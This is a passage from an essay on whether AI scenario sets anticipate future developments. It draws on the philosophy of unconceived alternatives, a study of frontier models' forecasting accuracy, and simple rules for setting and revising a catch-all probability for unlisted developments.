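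Scenario sets also influence each other and the events they describe. If a government reads a set's warning of a disaster and prevents it, the set gets no credit for a useful warning. If companies read a scenario and build what it describes, the set looks complete because they followed it. Back-tests cannot separate these effects from foresight, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

What past scenario sets missed may also be a poor guide to what current sets miss. Philosophers of science have debated a version of this problem for two decades.

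### Unconceived alternatives in science

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals. This works only if they have thought of all the serious rivals, and he believes the history of science shows that they usually haven't. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry "Underdetermination of Scientific Theory" gives the example of theories of motion, from Aristotle through Descartes and Newton to the present. The evidence available at each stage also supported the later theories, which nobody had yet conceived.

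Kyle Stanford examines Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin thought that parents' features directly caused the similar features of their offspring, and he did not consider that inherited material might be the common cause of both. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably overlooking serious alternatives too, though he concedes that history gives only fallible evidence for this.

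Some philosophers reply that today's science is better placed. Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that the failures of Darwin and two of his contemporaries were failures of individuals. A far larger community with more time may find what one person overlooks, and in these cases it soon did. Fahrbach's *How the Growth of Science Ended Theory Change* (2009) adds that at least 80 per cent of all scientific work dates from after 1950, and that practically all of the most successful theories have been stable since then. But science was already growing exponentially in 1900, so a physicist then could also have pointed out that most scientific work was recent, shortly before relativity and quantum theory arrived.

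In *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Ruhmkorff (2011) raises a different objection, about the sample. All of Kyle Stanford's main cases are theories that scientists later replaced, so each had an alternative. Nobody can add cases where no alternative existed, because nobody can prove that a theory has none. Ruhmkorff compares this to estimating how common tigers are without ever being able to say that a place has no tigers.

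This objection applies in full to an audit that starts from famous surprises, but not to one that starts from a neutral list of events. A neutral list also includes developments that the scenarios anticipated, so auditors can count those as well as the ones the scenarios missed.

The replies about today's science apply less well to AI scenarios. Scientists have had more than a century to study heredity, which has not changed in that time, while scenario writers have only a few years before their question changes. There are more scenario writers than in 2016, but the extra writers help only if they don't all start from the same assumptions. AI also has nothing like the scientific theories that have been stable since 1950, because its most promising technique has changed more than once in about a decade.

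Frost-Arnold's *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* draws a distinction that planners may find more useful, between theories nobody had conceived and theories scientists had conceived but rejected or ignored. Scientists had often already conceived the theory that was eventually accepted, so their failure to adopt it earlier is evidence of bad judgement rather than limited imagination. Most of the AI misses look like this. LeCun argued for learning by prediction in 2016, and the idea of a machine that converses is as old as the field. In-context learning from web text comes closest to being unconceived, but even there the work on meta-learning contained part of the idea. If this pattern holds, much of what is missing from a current set already exists in a technical paper or an obscure post where someone could find it.

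Philosophers also disagree about the right default. Mary Hesse proposed in 1976 that we should treat our own theories as no safer from radical change than past ones. Her critics reply that such arguments make present evidence irrelevant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* explains. A sensible compromise for scenario sets is to start from the past miss rate and change it only for a stated reason.

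### Whether scenario sets are becoming more complete

The best reason to expect improvement is that horizons have become shorter. The Stanford University panel looked 14 years ahead, while the events used to grade *AI 2027* occurred within 20 months of its publication. Authors also revise their sets more often and can learn from what they left out.

Faster change works against this, because a set has to cover everything that changes between its writing and the event. Suppose planners cut their horizon from ten years to two, and AI starts to change three times as fast. The new set must cover as much change as six years used to bring, so it should do better than the old one. If AI changes six times as fast, the set must cover twelve years' worth and should do worse. (Both speeds are invented, and nobody has a good measure of the real one.)

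The existing grades can't show whether scenario sets have improved, because auditors chose the developments differently and the time horizons were not comparable. A fair test would grade sets from several years, each against events in the two years after its publication, and use one rule to choose the events. Until someone runs such a test, it seems reasonable to think that sets have become better at anticipating developments one or two years ahead, and to assume nothing about five years ahead.

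### Whether AI models can fill the gaps

An organisation might ask an AI model what its scenarios leave out. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) give some reason for caution in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They built a test called CUSP from 4,760 scientific events between January 2024 and March 2026 and gave it to six models. The main results concern events after each model's training data ended.

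The models had to predict whether a described advance would happen by a given date. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 49.1 per cent of the time and the best models 52.6 per cent. Random guessing would have scored 50 per cent, and always answering "no" would have scored 57. The models' predicted dates also tended to be too late, with a median error of 6.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 26 months for the older GPT-4o.

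The models did much better when they could choose the answer from a list. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79.2 per cent of the time when asked which of four possible methods would lead to the advance. When it had to propose a method itself, its proposals scored only 3.3 out of 10 for resemblance to the one that worked. This gap matters more for scenario writing than the yes-or-no result, because finding an omission requires proposing an option that nobody has listed.

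The yes-or-no result is also hard to interpret. GPT-5.4 did barely better on events from before its training data ended, at about 50 per cent. Many of the false claims were small alterations of true ones, so the questions may partly test whether a model can spot a changed detail. They were not impossible, though, since on 100 AI events, people with the same background material as GPT-4o got 73.0 per cent right, while GPT-4o got 52.5 per cent. Many of the events had already happened when the people took part, and telling them to skip any they recognised may not have fully removed that advantage. GPT-4o was also an old model by then.

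Wu and colleagues limit their conclusion to individual events and leave open whether models are equally poor at predicting how a whole field will develop. Stronger models have also come out since. For now, a planner can reasonably use a model to suggest many candidates, but should not rely on it to judge which are feasible.

### Setting and revising a catch-all probability

A catch-all such as "something not on our list will happen" needs careful wording, because it is nearly certain to come true over any long period. If ten important developments occur and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of being unlisted, the chance that at least one is unlisted is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. It is more useful to estimate the chance that the next important development will be missing from the set. The planner should also say how detailed an entry must be to count as anticipating a development.

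The past miss rate gives a starting value. A simple rule, which treats every possible rate as equally likely beforehand, is

(misses + 1) / (developments + 2)

For *AI 2027* this gives 3/12, or 25 per cent, at the broad level and 8/12, or 67 per cent, at the detailed level. Someone deciding how much money to hold in reserve could use the broad figure, but someone relying on a specific safeguard should look at the detailed one. It is best to calculate the value before reading the scenarios, because people tend to give too little weight to what is missing from a list they have seen.

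The forecaster then adjusts the estimate and writes down the reason for each adjustment. A set that runs to 2030 should probably start above 25 per cent, because that figure comes from *AI 2027* over a much shorter period. A set written by people from very different fields might start a little lower.

A planner can use the same rule to revise the estimate. If three of the next five important developments are unlisted, the estimate rises from 25 per cent to 6/17, or 35 per cent; if none are, it falls to 3/17, or 18 per cent. A planner who doubts that the past resembles the present can count each old development as half. The starting estimate is then 2/7, or 29 per cent, and it rises to 42 per cent if three of the next five developments are unlisted.

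This method works only if somebody notices the surprises. Software engineers estimate how many unknown faults remain from how often new ones turn up, and *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) applies the idea to self-driving cars, provided that people are actually looking for surprises. An organisation could have one person list important developments every three months and check them against the scenario set. The comparison with software is limited because fixing a fault leaves one fewer to find, whereas adding last year's surprise to a scenario set does not prevent new ones from arising.

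A team should lower its catch-all when it thinks of a new scenario and raise it when an unlisted one occurs. Suppose a team with a catch-all of 25 per cent realises that a court might order a company to delete a model, and gives this a 3 per cent chance of being the next important development. The team subtracts those 3 points from the catch-all, leaving 22 per cent. If instead a court issues such an order before the team has listed the possibility, the team records another miss, and the catch-all rises from 3/12 to 4/13, or 31 per cent. A team could reduce its catch-all to almost nothing by listing enough scenarios, so it should set a minimum in advance. One candidate is the lower end of the back-test interval, which is 6 per cent for *AI 2027* at the broad level.
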